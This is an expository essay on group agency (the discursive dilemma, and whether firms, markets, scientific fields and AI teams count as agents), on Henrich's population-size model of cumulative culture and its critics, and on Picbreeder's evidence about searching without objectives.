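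### When majorities contradict one another

Suppose three researchers in the 1970s have to decide whether to try antibiotics on patients with stomach ulcers. They agree to run the trial if and only if bacteria can live in the stomach and antibiotics would kill any bacteria there.

| Researcher | Can bacteria live in the stomach? | Would antibiotics kill them there? | Are both true, so that we should run the trial? |
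|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each researcher's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not. The researchers run the trial if they vote on the first two questions and follow the result, but not if they vote only on the trial.

A group's majority votes on the reasons for a decision can support a conclusion that most of its members reject. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, called this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges, but it can affect any group that tries to give reasons for its decisions. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the protection works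 and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the company voted on each condition separately, it would adopt a policy that every worker rejects.

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid the problem in every case if it has all of these properties:

1. It works for every combination of judgements that the members might hold, provided that each member's own judgements are rational (universal domain).
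2. It treats members equally, so exchanging two members' judgements makes no difference (anonymity).
3. It treats statements equally. The group's judgement on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and in the same way for every statement (systematicity).
4. The group's judgements are themselves rational. For each statement, the group accepts either the statement or its negation but not both, and it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

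The ulcer case proves this for three people. Two researchers accept that bacteria can live in the stomach, two accept that antibiotics would kill them, and two accept that these statements are not both true. Under the second and third properties, the group must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, the fourth property requires it to accept the opposite of the third, that the first two are both true, although it has rejected each of them.

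This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also excludes rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity. The full theorem covers any group of two or more people whose questions include two independent statements, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the properties. Majority voting works if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgements are consistent. But a group can't count on its disagreements fitting this pattern. It can instead give one member the final say, which breaks anonymity, or vote on some questions first and derive its other judgements from the results, which breaks systematicity. The three researchers would then run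 the trial.

### Judgements that belong to the group

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argued that the dilemma also arises over time, so a group can't avoid it by voting on connected questions at separate meetings. A political party might vote in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending and in September for more spending on everything else. Each position can win a majority even if every member is consistent throughout the year, but the party can't carry out all three without borrowing. A laboratory could get into the same difficulty if it votes one year on which results to trust and the next on which experiments to run.

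Pettit thought that a group with a purpose would be under great pressure to avoid such contradictions, because a group that contradicted itself could neither pursue its purpose effectively nor persuade outsiders that it was serious. It must therefore sometimes let its earlier judgements override what its members now think about a question. Once a group does this, knowing every member's opinion on a question may not tell us what the group will conclude. Pettit inferred that such groups are agents in their own right, although he denied that this requires collective consciousness.

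That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Anyone who knows the three researchers' rule and their votes on the first two questions can work out whether they will run the trial, even though their votes on the trial itself don't determine this.

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, make a broader version of this objection. They argue that the case for irreducible group agents, which can't be explained by looking at their members, assumes that such an explanation is possible only if systematicity holds. If one member's doubts about safety persuade colleagues to vote against a proposal on cost, the group's judgement on cost depends on more than what its members think about cost, so systematicity fails. We can still explain the judgement by describing what the members said to one another. Alexander and Morley examined how a powerful international regulatory board reaches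 its judgements, and found that each of the theorem's conditions can fail for similarly ordinary reasons. They accept that irreducible group agents are possible but see little evidence that any exist.

Flanagan (2017) replies differently in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepting that groups have intentions but doubting that those intentions have to be rational. Flanagan points out that people can tell us what they intend, whereas we can identify a group's intention only through the rule that produces it, such as a majority vote. When judges on a court produce contradictory majorities, they don't hold another vote on which judgement to change. Flanagan concludes that group agency is not wholly rational. This is a useful correction to Pettit, whose argument shows that inconsistent groups tend to do badly but not that real groups become consistent.

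In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, the most recent critic, Spiegel (2026), regards group agents as a convenient way of speaking about people who have coordinated their intentions. Thermodynamics describes a gas more simply than describing every molecule would, but we can derive the laws of thermodynamics from the behaviour of the molecules. And when a group's votes contradict one another, we could conclude that its members have failed to form a common intention. Spiegel also discusses the roughly $5 billion fine that American regulators imposed on Facebook for violating users' privacy. The fine shows how the law treats companies, but it doesn't prove that a company exists over and above its people, and employees who knew nothing of the offence may bear the costs.

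These are good objections to the claim that a group agent is something more than its organised members, but they matter less for predicting what a group will do. A gas consists only of molecules, yet it can burst its container. Even if we could trace every decision of a company to its staff, the company might pursue the same goal for decades, replace people who object and find ways around obstacles. We need to know about this persistence when we ask whether a population has a direction of its own.

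### Applying the tests

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, tests groups for the same three features as any other agent: representations, goals and the capacity to act on the two together. Pettit adds that an agent has to do this robustly, over time and as circumstances change. For instance, it should revise a belief when it meets contrary evidence, and look for another route to its goal if one is blocked.

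List counts a group's behaviour as evidence of agency if we can't explain it without attributing goals and beliefs to the group. Economists explain firms this way, and scholars of international relations explain states this way. But we would gain nothing by attributing a goal to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as a group. List thinks even workers on strike remain separate agents, although they cooperate and may share an intention.

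| Group | Goals of its own | Representations of its own | Robust pursuit of its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes, in its accounts, forecasts and plans | Yes |
| Market | No | Partly, in its prices | No |
| Scientific field | No | A shared literature that contradicts itself | No |
| Large laboratory collaboration | Yes, within its project | Yes, in the results it has approved | Usually |
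| AI team without a central controller | Usually not | A shared archive at most | Usually not |
| AI team with a central controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the controller can revise its plans |

Suppose the firm selling lacquered cans loses its lacquer supplier. Its managers will look for another, and if they resign, their successors will take over the search. The board may learn that customers now prefer glass and change the plan. The firm's goal of making a profit can outlast everyone who works there. A company whose divisions keep undoing each other's work is less of an agent than one with a single strategy.

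Markets are not agents, although they are easy to mistake for them. Pettit regards the bond market as only a network of traders, even though newspapers report that it wants a government to spend less. A trader who expects bonds to rise in price buys from one who expects them to fall, and the market never has to decide who is right. The price reflects what both traders know, so it is somewhat like a representation. It also adjusts to events, but that doesn't require a goal, since a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl without having one. As Hayek argued, a market serves no single set of ends. If a government closed the bond market, the traders would look for other ways to make money, and nobody would be pursuing a goal on the market's behalf.

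A scientific field is a harder case, because its members share standards and many of them share the goal of understanding their subject. People also say that the medical community understands how a virus spreads, as if the community had a mind. In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg argue that we should treat such statements as "loose talk". On their account, the statement is appropriate if at least one member understands how the virus spreads, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated this in the way the community expects.

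Khalifa and Goldberg apply this to Copernicus, who in 1543 published his theory that the planets go round the Sun. On their account, we may say that the astronomy community understood planetary orbits that year, even though most astronomers rejected the theory. This sounds odd, but they are proposing how people should use such sentences, not describing how people do. The example also shows how little a field resembles an agent. An agent that accepted Copernicus's theory would have had to give up the view that the Sun goes round the Earth, whereas astronomy included supporters of both views for decades.

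Khalifa and Goldberg limit their argument to whole disciplines and leave the question of laboratories open. Pettit, by contrast, includes even a small group of colleagues doing joint research in his list of groups that have a purpose. In a hypothetical larger case, 3,000 physicists run one particle detector. An elected board decides what to measure, and a committee has to approve every paper before it appears in all their names. The collaboration may then announce a result that hundreds of its members doubt, and its earlier decisions about which data to trust limit what it can say later. If part of the detector fails, the board changes the schedule and carries on. This collaboration passes the tests, but only for matters that concern the detector. If the same physicists shared the machine but published separately, they would be more like a small scientific field.

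### Teams of AI systems

The same contrast applies to AI. Suppose 100 AI agents share an archive of results, and each chooses its own next experiment. The Station, a research environment for language models, works roughly like this. The members may be goal-directed explorers, but the team is no more an agent than a scientific field is. One member can build on a result that another considers mistaken, and neither has to persuade the other first.

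If the team gains a controller that keeps a list of accepted results, ranks the team's goals and assigns every experiment, the team as a whole now passes the tests, but it may be simpler to locate the agency in the controller. Such a group avoids the discursive dilemma by giving one member the final say. If the controller makes all the judgements and the other members are bounded tools, the controller is the agent and the others are its instruments. If the controller is a person, the goals are that person's, which is roughly what people mean when they propose bounded tools with human selectors.

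But group agency doesn't require a central controller. The workers who own their company have no boss, and their procedure commits them to a decision they all oppose. An AI team could similarly have a rule that its members vote on individual findings, treat those that win as settled, and carry out whatever experiments follow from them. The program that counts the votes could be very simple, yet the team might persist with a line of research that none of its members would have chosen. We could miss this if we tested the members one at a time.

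List takes the comparison between groups and AI further, suggesting that group agents are themselves AI systems with social instead of electronic hardware. A company and a robot both combine information from different sources and need some consistency as a whole to function. The comparison is imperfect because a company's attitudes and actions depend entirely on those of its members, whereas an AI system's designers only influence what it becomes, and it may then operate with little human involvement. A team of AI agents has features of both, since its members are electronic but its organisation is social.

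List is mainly interested in who is responsible when such agents cause harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed this gap. AI systems may create similar gaps even if their designers, owners and operators are all careful. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody else has agreed to accept liability.

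A group can be held responsible in this way only if it is an agent. If a market or a loosely connected AI team causes harm, only its members and the people who designed or authorised it can be held responsible. A team that isn't an agent may therefore be harder to hold to account, though it may also be less likely to pursue a harmful goal persistently.

### Open-ended without being an agent

A scientific field can keep producing results that are both new and learnable while failing every test of agency. Its inconsistency may even help. Chemists in the 1780s could work on phlogiston and its rival at the same time because nobody had to decide on behalf of chemistry which theory was true. A group agent needs a consistent view, though that view can be that it doesn't know which theory is true. It can then fund work on both, as the planner in Kitcher's model divides chemists between two methods.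 But it will support only the options that it judges worthwhile under its own procedures.

Agency also comes in degrees, and a population moves towards it when an authority holds the members to one plan. If a ministry set a goal for a whole scientific field, decided which findings counted as settled and moved money whenever a project fell behind, the field would come to resemble the detector collaboration. It might reach the ministry's goal sooner, but it would be less likely to follow a result unrelated to that goal. The "mission economies" that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have a milder effect on markets of AI agents, because they would fix only the goal.

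A population can also contain agents without being an agent itself. Firms in a market are an example, as are some laboratories in a scientific field. Conversely, an AI agent could consist of parts that are not agents. Suppose a company connects three bounded tools. The first proposes research questions, the second tests possible answers, and the third decides which results to follow up and records the plan for the next round. The combination is a goal-directed explorer even though none of the tools is, so showing that every component is a bounded tool doesn't show that the system contains no explorer. A person can prevent this by choosing the questions, but approving whatever the first tool proposes leaves the choice to the system.

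## Population size and cumulative culture, from 2004

A population can build up skills over many generations even if it is not an agent. Hardly anyone could invent a seagoing canoe from nothing, but people can learn to build one from their elders and occasionally improve the design. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for skills and knowledge that people improve over generations beyond what any one person could invent alone. If this improvement depends mostly on how many people copy one another, each member may need to explore very little.

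### Copying the best performer

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a simple model of this process. N people each have some level of skill at, say, making nets. In each generation:

1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before.
2. Most learners fall short. The most likely result is a skill α below that of the person they copied, and α is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
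3. Results vary by an amount that depends on β. Through luck, mistakes or experiments, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.
4. The best of these learners becomes the person whom the next generation copies.

Henrich assumed that skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the right. If the most likely skill is m, the probability that a learner ends up at or below some level x is

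exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β)),

and the average skill is m + 0.577β. The probability that all N learners end up at or below x is the first expression raised to the power N, which equals

exp(−e^(−(x − m − β ln N)/β)).

This is the same curve moved to the right by β ln N, so the best of N learners has an expected skill of m + β(0.577 + ln N). The next generation aims at that level and typically lands α below it. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

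Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Average skill improves if Δz is positive, which requires more than N* = e^(α/β − 0.577) learners. With β = 1 and α = 5, N* is about 83, so average skill falls by 0.73 per generation among 40 learners and rises by 0.88 among 200. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies N* by about 2.7, so at a ratio of 8 it is nearly 1,700.

Careful experiments and lucky mistakes enter the model in the same way, by contributing to β. A larger β speeds up improvement because the next generation ignores the failures. So nobody has to explore on purpose, but learners do have to recognise the best performer, which Henrich assumed they always do. He also considered learners who copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents. This multiplies Δz by p, which slows any change but leaves the critical number the same.

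### Tasmania

Henrich wanted to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. Between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge between Tasmania and Australia. When Europeans arrived some ten thousand years later, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear from the record, though stone tools gradually got better.

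The model can produce both trends at once. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 people from whom a learner could acquire a given skill. Suppose the number had been 4,000 before the sea rose, and let β = 1.

| Number of learners | Change per generation in a simple skill (α = 5) | Change per generation in a complex skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 800 | +2.3 | −0.7 |

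After the drop, people keep improving the simple skill, but more slowly, while the complex one decays. If α stayed fixed, the decay would never end. Henrich supposed that people eventually settle for simpler techniques, which have a smaller α or a larger β.

Other researchers thought Tasmanians had given up tools that weren't worth making in a cool climate with plenty of seals. Henrich compared them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who ate similar food in a colder climate. The Fuegians had bows, barbed spears, several kinds of net and sewn canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison counts against a purely climatic explanation, though it involves very few societies.

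Tasmanians could also have lost some skills by chance, but then somebody should have reinvented them in the thousands of years that followed. In Henrich's model, individuals can reinvent a lost skill repeatedly without lasting effect, because too few people learn from them to preserve it. If the model is right, a talented explorer's discoveries may not last in a small, isolated population.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its application to Tasmania. They argued that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which seems to contradict the model's prediction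 that harder skills are lost first. Henrich's longer list of lost technologies includes tools that Tasmanians may never have had. Vaesen and colleagues also list "seaworthy bark canoes" among the difficult things Tasmanians made, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that people in small societies copy the best performer. Many learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations the effect of population size disappears if everyone learns only from a parent or copies what most people do. A shrinking population could make up for its losses by practising more.

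Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the model does not require people to copy the best performer all the time. If people learn first from their parents and later switch to somebody more successful, p is above zero and the critical number still applies. They argue that the studies of parental learning cited by Vaesen and colleagues support this sequence. This is a good answer to the objection about copying, but they left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it. The reply therefore does not explain why people would lose something as simple as a bone point, which leaves Tasmania as weak evidence for the model, even if the model is sound.

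### Toolkits on islands and continents

Islands in the Pacific offer a better test, because researchers can estimate how much contact each had with others. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. In the science writer Matt Ridley's account of the scoring, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16, one for each working part. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. The fit was loose, however. The Trobriand Islands had more than five times as many people as Tikopia but fewer kinds of tool, 19 compared with 22.

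Results elsewhere conflict. By 2016, Vaesen and colleagues had found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, and only two supported the theory. One was the Pacific study, and the other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which found that among 40 small-scale farming and herding societies, the larger ones had more tools, and more complex tools. Mark Collard also co-wrote Vaesen's critique. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) notes that in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicted complex tools better than population density did.

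Henrich and colleagues objected that most of the negative studies counted the people in each group, while the theory is about the number of people who share information. A band of 50 hunters may learn from hundreds of people in neighbouring bands. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, add that population size only limits how complex a toolkit can become. People also need a reason to make complex tools, and food shortages may give them one.

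This makes the conflicting results easier to reconcile but the theory harder to refute, because a large population with simple tools no longer counts against it. The strongest evidence against it would be a small population that kept very complex tools for a long time without outside contact, but researchers rarely know enough about past contact to be sure they have found one.

Even the positive results may have another explanation. Larger societies usually have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can spend more time practising a difficult craft. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither supportive study controlled for this. If specialisation explains the results, larger societies may sustain complex technology because their members divide the work, rather than because there are more people to copy.

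### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, turned the 2004 model into a general account of invention. They argue that innovation doesn't depend on particular geniuses, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron. They cite multiple discovery as evidence, noting that at least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

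In their account, three factors influence how fast a society innovates, and each corresponds to a term in the model:

- Sociality is the number of people from whom a learner can learn (N). Trade, cities and the internet increase it.
- Transmission fidelity is how accurately people copy. High fidelity means a low α. Teaching, writing and simpler manufacturing methods all help.
- Variance is how much people differ in what they take from the same example (β). It tends to be higher where people tolerate unusual behaviour.

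In the model, doubling the population adds 0.69β to the change in skill per generation. With β = 1, better teaching that reduced α by 0.69 would have the same effect. But if people copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero, so everyone would soon have the best performer's skill and nobody would ever exceed it.

The factors can also work against one another. For example, variance falls if everyone can see and copy the same successful person. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that there is probably a best level of connection between people, but that real societies are still well below it. Their evidence on variance is less direct. Among 68 countries, those where people's values differ more tend to be more innovative, but these countries also differ in many other ways.

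They name three sources of innovation: incremental improvement, the recombination of existing ideas, and luck. Charles Goodyear, for example, discovered how to make rubber durable when he accidentally touched some to a hot stove. They acknowledge that such stories are only examples and that nobody has systematically measured how often luck matters.

The comparison with neurons also fits Goodyear less well than it first seems. He knew about the problems with rubber from a company that made it, so he could see that the accident had solved one. Muthukrishna and Henrich say that people need a "prepared mind" to benefit from luck, and that they get it from the ideas around them. Goodyear didn't have to plan the discovery, but it mattered that he knew what would be worth finding. The learners in the 2004 model need to know less, since they only have to see whose nets are best.

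### Experiments on groups

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size with a computer game. According to Derex and Mesoudi, players watched demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. In larger groups, the tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and the group was more likely to keep making different kinds. In another experiment, which Muthukrishna and Henrich describe, the first generation were experts. Skill then declined faster and further when newcomers had fewer people to learn from, much as Henrich had proposed for Tasmania.

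By 2020 five experiments from four research groups had found that larger groups do better. In one exception, participants made paper aeroplanes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants, and the planes flew further over time only when participants had a single teacher. But those with several teachers had to watch each one for a minute and a half, in random order, so they couldn't concentrate on the best. This supports the idea that selection matters as much as numbers. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the task and the measure of success, and the participants only had to get better at the task.

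In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size. Players could improve a product in small steps along different routes, or combine results from separate routes into something better. In the fully connected groups, players copied whoever was doing best and soon converged on similar solutions. The partly connected groups were slower at first but kept more variety, and some found complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

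In Zollman's networks, limited contact helps a community discover which of two options is better. Here it helped because players could develop different inventions separately and then combine them. Players who couldn't see the leader's solution carried on with their own, so no player had to choose the less promising route for the good of the group.

However, the researchers designed the task so that combining routes would be beneficial. Derex and Mesoudi warn that in real populations, isolation also makes people more likely to lose skills. When models include both effects, innovations accumulate fastest at intermediate levels of connection. Occasional contact may also be too brief for anyone to learn a difficult skill.

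### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether people have to understand a technology to improve it, in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and saw the previous person's last two designs and the speed of each.

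The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In a second version, participants could also pass on a written theory. Understanding still didn't improve overall, because people tended to inherit a theory about only one of the two physical effects that mattered, and this narrowed what they tried. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) concludes more generally that solutions can accumulate through selective copying without causal understanding, although a partial understanding can help people make small improvements.

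The psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues disagree, arguing that people improve tools by technical reasoning (working out how physical objects will act on one another) and that copying mainly gives them something to reason about. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), they partly replicated the wheel experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster.

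Neither result settles how much understanding people generally need. A person may have a feel for what works that a test with pairs of wheels doesn't detect. Even if the 2019 result is right, the wheel was very easy to improve without understanding it, because there were only four weights to move and every attempt produced an exact speed. Nobody had to think of putting weights on the spokes or decide to aim for speed. The experiment is good evidence that people with little insight can improve a design when somebody else has set the problem, but much weaker evidence that they could find new problems.

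### When technology keeps growing

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, let the problems change too. They represent a society's technology as a string of zeros and ones, and its needs, problems and goals as another string. The closer the match between the strings, the more effective the technology. Effectiveness, E, is 1 minus the number of single edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. The society's resources are then

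R = (length of the problem string × E) − (length of the technology string × (1 − E)).

If the technology is 1011 and the problems are 10111, adding one digit would make them match. E is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and R is 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.2. With two strings of 100 digits and the same effectiveness, R would be 60. Harder problems offer larger rewards, but a poor fit lowers R more when the technology is complex. When the strings are equally long, R is positive only if E is above 0.5.

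Resources determine how many changes a society can try in each generation. Each change removes, flips or adds a digit in one of the strings. The society always adopts a change that improves the match. It adopts any other change to its technology with probability 1 − η, and any other change to its problems with probability 1 − λ. A society therefore changes more or less at random when η and λ are low, and rejects more of the changes that don't improve the match as they rise.

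Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of η and λ they tried, for up to 10,000 generations. About 98% of the runs ended because the society had used up its resources. With η = 0.95 and λ = 0.80, the combination that most often avoided this, 11.4% of societies reached the final generation. Open-ended growth, in which both strings keep getting longer, had three conditions:

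1. Chance has to keep disturbing the match between technology and problems, but selection has to be stronger than chance. When η and λ were both 0.99, most societies either collapsed or got stuck with strings of about 11 digits.
2. Selection has to favour additions. There are more ways to lengthen a string than to shorten or alter it, so a society that keeps looking for a better match will tend to find it by adding something.
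3. Resources have to grow, so that the society can try more changes and find more of the useful additions.

The results depend on some generous assumptions. Every digit added to the problems increases the possible reward, whereas some real problems aren't worth solving. Societies divide their effort evenly between changing technology and changing problems, and never trade or fight with one another. A longer string also isn't necessarily open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, since an observer might learn nothing from the extra digits.

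Still, the 2025 model lets a society take on new problems, which Henrich's model does not. His learners can keep getting better at making nets, but they never want anything else. In the 2025 model, a society with λ = 0.80 accepts a fifth of the new problems that its technology is no better at solving. Cao and Yang's "exploratory populations" would similarly keep ideas that look useless by current standards. But the new problems in the 2025 model come from random changes, and the model has no individual members, so it can't show whether anyone has to look for new problems deliberately. A population of bounded tools could get its problems from people or from a random generator, though with a generator it would need enough resources to survive a great many bad problems.

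## Picbreeder: discovery by many users without a shared goal, from 2007

In Winters and Charbonneau's model, every change is random and a formula determines which changes are kept. Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, also made random changes, but its users chose which to keep, breeding pictures much as people breed dogs. The program never chose what to make next and the users had no common goal, so the site is the closest experiment so far to a population of bounded tools with human selectors.

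### How the site worked

Each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions. For every point, the program gives the network the horizontal position x, the vertical position y and the distance from the centre, and the network returns a colour. If a network sets the brightness to the bell curve 2e^(−x²) − 1, the brightness is the same at x and −x (about 0.56 at both 0.5 and −0.5), so the left half of the picture mirrors the right. Functions that later build on this one can inherit the symmetry. A sine function similarly produces stripes.

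A session went as follows:

1. The program showed the user 15 pictures, which came either from small random networks or from variations on a published picture.
2. The user selected one or more of them.
3. The program copied the selected networks with random changes. It altered the strengths of connections and occasionally added a function or a connection, so networks could grow.
4. The user repeated this until they had a picture they wanted to publish.
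5. Anyone could then "branch" the published picture, which meant starting a session from a copy of it. The original stayed on the site.

People usually tire of breeding pictures after 10 to 20 generations. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) found in *Picbreeder* that the average published picture took about 20 generations in its own session but had 151 generations behind it in total, from about ten earlier sessions. About 88% of published pictures branched from another picture.

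Branching also let users follow their own tastes without having to agree, as scientists in a field can pursue different theories. On an earlier site, the Living Image Project, visitors voted on a single shared set of pictures, and after 14 months and 8,346 votes they had completed only 25 generations.

By August 2010, users had published over 7,500 pictures, and over 500 people had registered. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years. Users had therefore published fewer than 2,500 pictures in the last four of those years. They may have lost interest or found it harder to breed anything new, but in either case the record is not evidence of endless novelty.

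The active population was also small. The ten most prolific users published more than half of the top-rated pictures, one person published over 2,500, and most visitors only looked. The total number of generations behind a picture barely correlated with its average rating (0.09).

The users' choices clearly mattered. Users bred recognisable faces, insects, landscapes and planets, but when Secretan and colleagues let the program select at random for a similar number of generations, the pictures had some structure and didn't look like anything familiar.

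### From an alien face to a car

Kenneth Stanley, the computer scientist whose group built the site, made its best-known discovery. According to the University of Central Florida (2015), he branched from an alien face that another user had bred, intending to breed more alien faces. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* reports that the face's round eyes moved lower by chance and began to look like wheels, so Stanley changed course and bred a sports car. He later said, "I was not trying to breed a car".

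Similarly, a picture of a skull appeared after 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

People remember surprising stories more easily than dull ones, so a few of them don't show how discoveries usually happened. The ratings are better evidence. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated offspring, compared with 0.09 for all pictures, but most top-rated pictures did not have a top-rated parent. Popularity was therefore a useful guide to which pictures were worth branching, but a site that kept only its popular pictures would have discarded the parents of most later favourites.

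### The same pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a program could find six pictures from Picbreeder again when given them as targets. They made 20 attempts at each picture, with up to 30,000 generations per attempt. They used Picbreeder's method of varying networks, but with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15.

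A formula replaced the user. It compared each candidate with the target on the brightness of every point and on the change in brightness between neighbouring points. If a feature had the value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference counted as

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|).

The candidate's score was 1 minus the square of the average d. An attempt succeeded if the score exceeded 0.75, which means the average d had to be below 0.5.

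| Target | Successes in 20 attempts | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections when successful | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

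The formula did work when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left only the strengths of five connections to find. Under those conditions, 19 of 20 attempts succeeded.

They attribute the failures to what the formula rewarded. The user who first bred the eye went through about seven generations of pictures that looked nothing like an eye. The one successful automated attempt took about 400 times as many generations, passing through pictures that did resemble one. It improved the resemblance one patch at a time, and each patch needed extra network structure, which would also explain why the successful networks were so large.

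The comparison of 74 generations with 30,000 leaves out everything users bred that didn't lead to the skull. In total, users of the site went through roughly 140,000 generations, or about 2.1 million pictures, and found thousands they thought worth publishing. A single automated attempt at the skull, by contrast, assessed up to 4.5 million pictures without finding it.

A more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley picked their targets after users had found them. Any particular picture is an unlikely result, just as any particular person is unlikely to win a lottery that somebody will certainly win. They acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They reply that we should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things, since evolution has never produced the same species twice. That is a reasonable standard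 for an open-ended system, but it means that the users and the program had different tasks, and that searching without a target is not a way to get a specific picture such as the skull.

### The argument against objectives

Stanley and Joel Lehman drew a general conclusion from results like these and later set it out in a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. A search with an objective needs some way to measure progress towards it. If the objective is modest, the steps towards it probably resemble it, so the measure works. But the stepping stones to an ambitious result rarely look like the result. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states the rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less a measure of progress helps in choosing where to go. Measuring resemblance more accurately would make the search worse, because the doughnut would score even lower as a skull. Stanley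 and Lehman therefore recommend keeping things because they are interesting in themselves, without asking what they will lead to.

This is a strong argument against ranking candidates by how much they resemble the goal. It is a weaker argument against pursuing a goal when people understand their subject, because they can work backwards from the goal, as the engineers of the Manhattan Project did once most of the basic science existed.

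Stanley and Lehman's alternative also needs some standard of what is interesting, which the users supplied on Picbreeder. Novelty alone is a poor standard. Stanley and colleagues accept that novelty search runs out of interesting results within days. In a maze, for instance, once the program has reached every location, it can only produce increasingly erratic routes.

### The same picture from two different networks

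A later experiment showed that a program can produce the skull with a different search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. They rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computes, replaced its connection strengths with random ones and trained it to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps, the copy looked identical to the original.

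So Woolley and Stanley's failures came from combining a target with a particular kind of search, not from the target alone. But Kumar and colleagues could train a network to draw the skull only because someone had already bred that image.

The two networks are very different inside. Each function in them produces a pattern that researchers can view as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early, and separate parts correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output, after 12 layers of disorganised patterns. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while in the trained network it only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast between networks that produce a butterfly and an apple.

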